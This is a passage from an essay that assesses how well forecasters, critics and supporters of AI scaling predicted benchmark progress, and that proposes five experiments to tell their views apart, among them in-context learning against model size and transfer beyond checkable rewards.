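Professional forecasters made a similar mistake when Steinhardt's research group paid them in August 2021 to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The record on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. When Steinhardt reviewed the forecasts in July 2022, the record was already 50.3%. The best MMLU score was about 11 points above the forecast, but image classifiers became resistant to deliberately misleading pictures more slowly than expected.

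The forecasting site limited how wide a range people could enter, which makes the error on MATH look worse than it was. Still, another group without that limit put the chance of a score above 50% at only about one in four, even for 2026. The record came from Minerva, a Google language model with additional training on mathematical text, so the result wasn't a pure test of scale. Afterward, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges.

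The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so a general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error. Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

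More recent forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) covers a survey from the end of 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

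However, that score came from solving five of 15 problems. A commenter pointed out that the previous leaders had each solved one problem, for a combined total of three, so GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. With so few problems, a model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. But other results point the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was more optimistic than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

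However, all these benchmarks have checkable answers. A critic who expected rapid progress on such tests but none towards learning a job would have predicted the scores as accurately as a supporter.

### Predictions by critics and supporters

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is perhaps the best-known critic of scaling. In Fortune (2025), he repeated the argument from his March 2022 article "Deep learning is hitting a wall" that the measures that had improved with scale didn't capture genuine comprehension. He gave no date or score that would show the phrase "hitting a wall" to be wrong. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus says that what industry insiders said in late 2024 confirmed his view that pure scaling would run out. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning have improved less than half as fast as the best models, which fits this narrow claim but not the broader claim that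 deep learning in general is hitting a wall.

His dated predictions are easier to grade. By his own count, all seven for 2024 were correct, with OpenAI's o3 as a possible exception, but several concerned business matters such as price wars and profits. For 2025 he correctly predicted that there would be no AGI. Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of that year. The outcome counts against Musk's guess but is weak evidence about scaling, because even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, placed the decisive steps in 2027.

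Marcus was less accurate about mathematics. In July 2025, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt predicted major progress on unsolved problems, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In September 2026, an AI system seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Mathematicians haven't yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. Others shared Marcus's doubts, though. In December 2024, the median forecast for such a result among more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

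A bet on image generators came closer to a proper test. In June 2022 Alexander bet a commenter $100 that AI would master compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly, in images by June 2025. At the time, DALL-E 2 couldn't draw, for example, a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table (Astral Codex Ten, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*). According to Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, Marcus thought such failures required fundamentally new approaches, while Alexander expected larger models of much the same kind to fix them.

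Alexander would win the bet if a model drew at least three of five complicated prompts correctly, with ten tries at each. Alexander (2025) recounts that an independent evaluator rejected his claim of victory in September 2022, that two more systems failed in January 2024, and that ChatGPT 4o succeeded in 2025. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the agreed terms but denies that AI has mastered compositionality.

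The arithmetic partly supports Marcus. A generator that drew each prompt correctly only 10% of the time would have a 65% chance of getting a given prompt right at least once in ten tries, and so a 77% chance of winning the bet. The bet also set a date but not a scale, so its outcome can't separate the effect of larger models from that of better designs. But critics had called the failure fundamental before known methods overcame it well enough to meet the bet's terms.

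Supporters have made mistakes too. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern Branwen predicted that the largest vision models would become robust to deliberately misleading images without special methods. In a 2025 note, he called this prediction unproven because researchers had stopped pursuing the idea. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that within six months a small model would perform like GPT-4 while constantly learning and updating its weights, but no such model appeared. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

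Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report (2020) tried to forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation it might need, partly by comparison with the brain, and when developers would be able to afford it. Her forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her assumptions about the importance of computation have held up well but that her date now looks about 20 years too late. The date remains untested because AGI doesn't exist yet. Even if her assumptions about computation are all correct, her estimate of how much AGI needs could still be wrong.

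### Five tests

The following tests would be more informative because the two sides have reasons to expect different results. The expectations in the table are reconstructions, and people on each side would need to give their own probabilities before anyone ran the tests.

| Test | Supporters expect | Critics expect | Access needed for a full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning against model size | Larger models keep gaining more from the same examples | The extra gain disappears once every model knows what the task is | Laboratories only, at frontier size |
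| People and models on identical new tasks | Models need about as little practice as people | People need much less on long or unfamiliar tasks | Outsiders can run it but can't check the training data |
| Lasting effects of one experience | A lasting gain, with older skills intact | Little gain, or damage to older skills | Outsiders for notes; laboratories for frontier weights |
| Abilities named in advance | They appear at about the predicted scale | Only abilities already visible in smaller models do | Laboratories only |
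| Transfer to work without checkable answers | Performance on that work improves too | Gains stay close to the training tasks | Laboratories only, for frontier models |

#### In-context learning against model size

Researchers would train models of at least five sizes on the same text with the same method, using several random seeds for each size. They would then test the models on tasks with invented rules and fit

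gain = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*N*)

where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* is the slope that matters. The gain is how much a fixed number of examples raises the log-odds of a right answer, compared with a prompt that explains the format clearly but doesn't reveal the rule.

Comparing a clearly worded prompt with and without examples addresses nostalgebraist's objection to prompting, since the clear prompt already specifies the task. Suppose a model scores 20% on a bare prompt, 55% on a clearly worded one and 60% after 32 examples. Clarifying the task accounts for 35 of the 40 points that the examples appear to add to the bare prompt. Researchers also need to put equal effort into the prompts for every model size, or fine-tune all the models on the same format with rules different from those being tested.

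Experiments should vary a model's depth separately from its number of parameters. janus liked the idea of training several models to find out whether tasks with many steps depend unusually strongly on depth. The GPT-3 experiments partly tested this, but Brown and colleagues trained each model size only once and used many tasks that could have appeared in the pretraining data.

#### Identical tasks and equal practice

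This test would give people and models the same new material, feedback and opportunity to take notes. Tasks should last from minutes to weeks, and researchers should record the whole learning curve, because a high first score may come from prior knowledge.

"Equal practice" needs a definition. If a person makes 20 attempts in a week, a model might make 20 in an hour or 2,000 in the same week. Comparing them after the same number of attempts shows how efficiently each learns from experience, while comparing them after equal hours or spending shows which is more useful to an employer. ARC-AGI-3 is a partial version of the test, based on actions in short games. CL-bench used longer material but had no human comparison.

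Researchers can't give people and models the same background, but they can vary how far the tasks are from familiar ones, for instance by changing more and more of the rules of an existing profession. A critic would expect models to fall behind people as the changes accumulate. Developers would have to let an auditor search their training data for similar tasks, since outsiders can't tell whether a model learned a task quickly or had already practiced ones like it.

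#### One experience and its later effects

Researchers would give one copy of a system a single experience, such as a correction from a user, and keep another copy as a control. After many unrelated sessions, they would ask both copies to recall the correction, apply it to a new case and draw a conclusion from it that nobody had stated. They would repeat this with hundreds of different experiences and retest a wide range of older skills.

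Branwen predicted in 2022 that continual learning would happen naturally in large models trained online, on data as it arrives. In 2025 he wrote that research continued to support this strongly but that developers weren't yet using it. Critics such as Patel and Sutton expect current methods to fall short. EBR-bench and similar tests measure how much models improve over several attempts by using notes, but they don't show whether one experience can usefully change a frontier model's weights.

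Small losses are hard to detect. If both copies answer about 80% of questions correctly, detecting a drop of one percentage point takes roughly 13,000 questions per copy, or fewer if both answer the same questions. Researchers should also report how many times the system replayed the experience internally. Replaying one correction a thousand times would still count as learning from one real example, but it could be too expensive to do for every user.

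#### Abilities named in advance

In this test, supporters and critics would register an ability, a way to measure it, a range of scale and a probability before a training run began. Supporters might give a 70% chance that a model trained with 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations will pass half of a specified set of tasks, while critics might give 20%. Researchers would keep the training method fixed, or at least record every change to it.

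It is a harder test to name an ability that smaller models show no sign of. An ability they already partly have is a poor choice, because a simple trend line would predict it, and most forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a trend line. Methods for predicting abilities from small models have worked, but on benchmarks whose thresholds researchers already knew.

Once developers know what the ability is, they can also buy training data for it, so an independent group would need to keep the tasks secret. The developer would ideally train more than one model, since runs of the same size can differ, but few laboratories would pay to repeat a frontier training run. Laboratories also rarely publish how much computation they use, which is one reason public forecasts give dates rather than amounts of computation.

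#### Transfer beyond checkable rewards

To measure transfer, a developer would save a model before reinforcement learning, train it only on tasks that a program can check, and compare the two versions on other kinds of work. Experts who don't know which version produced an answer might judge lesson plans, legal strategies or proposals for research. A simple measure is

transfer = (gain in log-odds on untrained work)/(gain in log-odds on trained tasks)

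If success at coding rises from 40% to 80% while experts' approval of legal strategies rises from 40% to 50%, the gains in log-odds are 1.79 and 0.41, so transfer is 0.41/1.79, or about 0.23. Supporters of the claim should expect this figure to be well above zero and perhaps to grow with scale.

In January 2025, Marcus made a low-confidence prediction in line with the critics' view. He wrote that new models might be quite good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality synthetic data, but only slightly better than GPT-4 at others. The impressive results in mathematics don't refute this, because mathematicians or a program can check a proof even when the problem was open and had no answer key.

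Owen and Bye's experiment on inventing a training method is relevant to this question, but it had a measurable target and didn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Outsiders could run a small-scale test with open models. To test a frontier model, they would need a copy from before reinforcement learning and a full list of the model's training tasks. Without the list, they could mistake gains from training on a few thousand purchased legal documents for transfer from coding.

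The experts' judgments are another weak point, because experts may prefer longer or more fluent answers. Researchers should therefore match the length of the answers and, where possible, wait for actual outcomes. That might take a term for a lesson plan and could take years for a proposed line of research.
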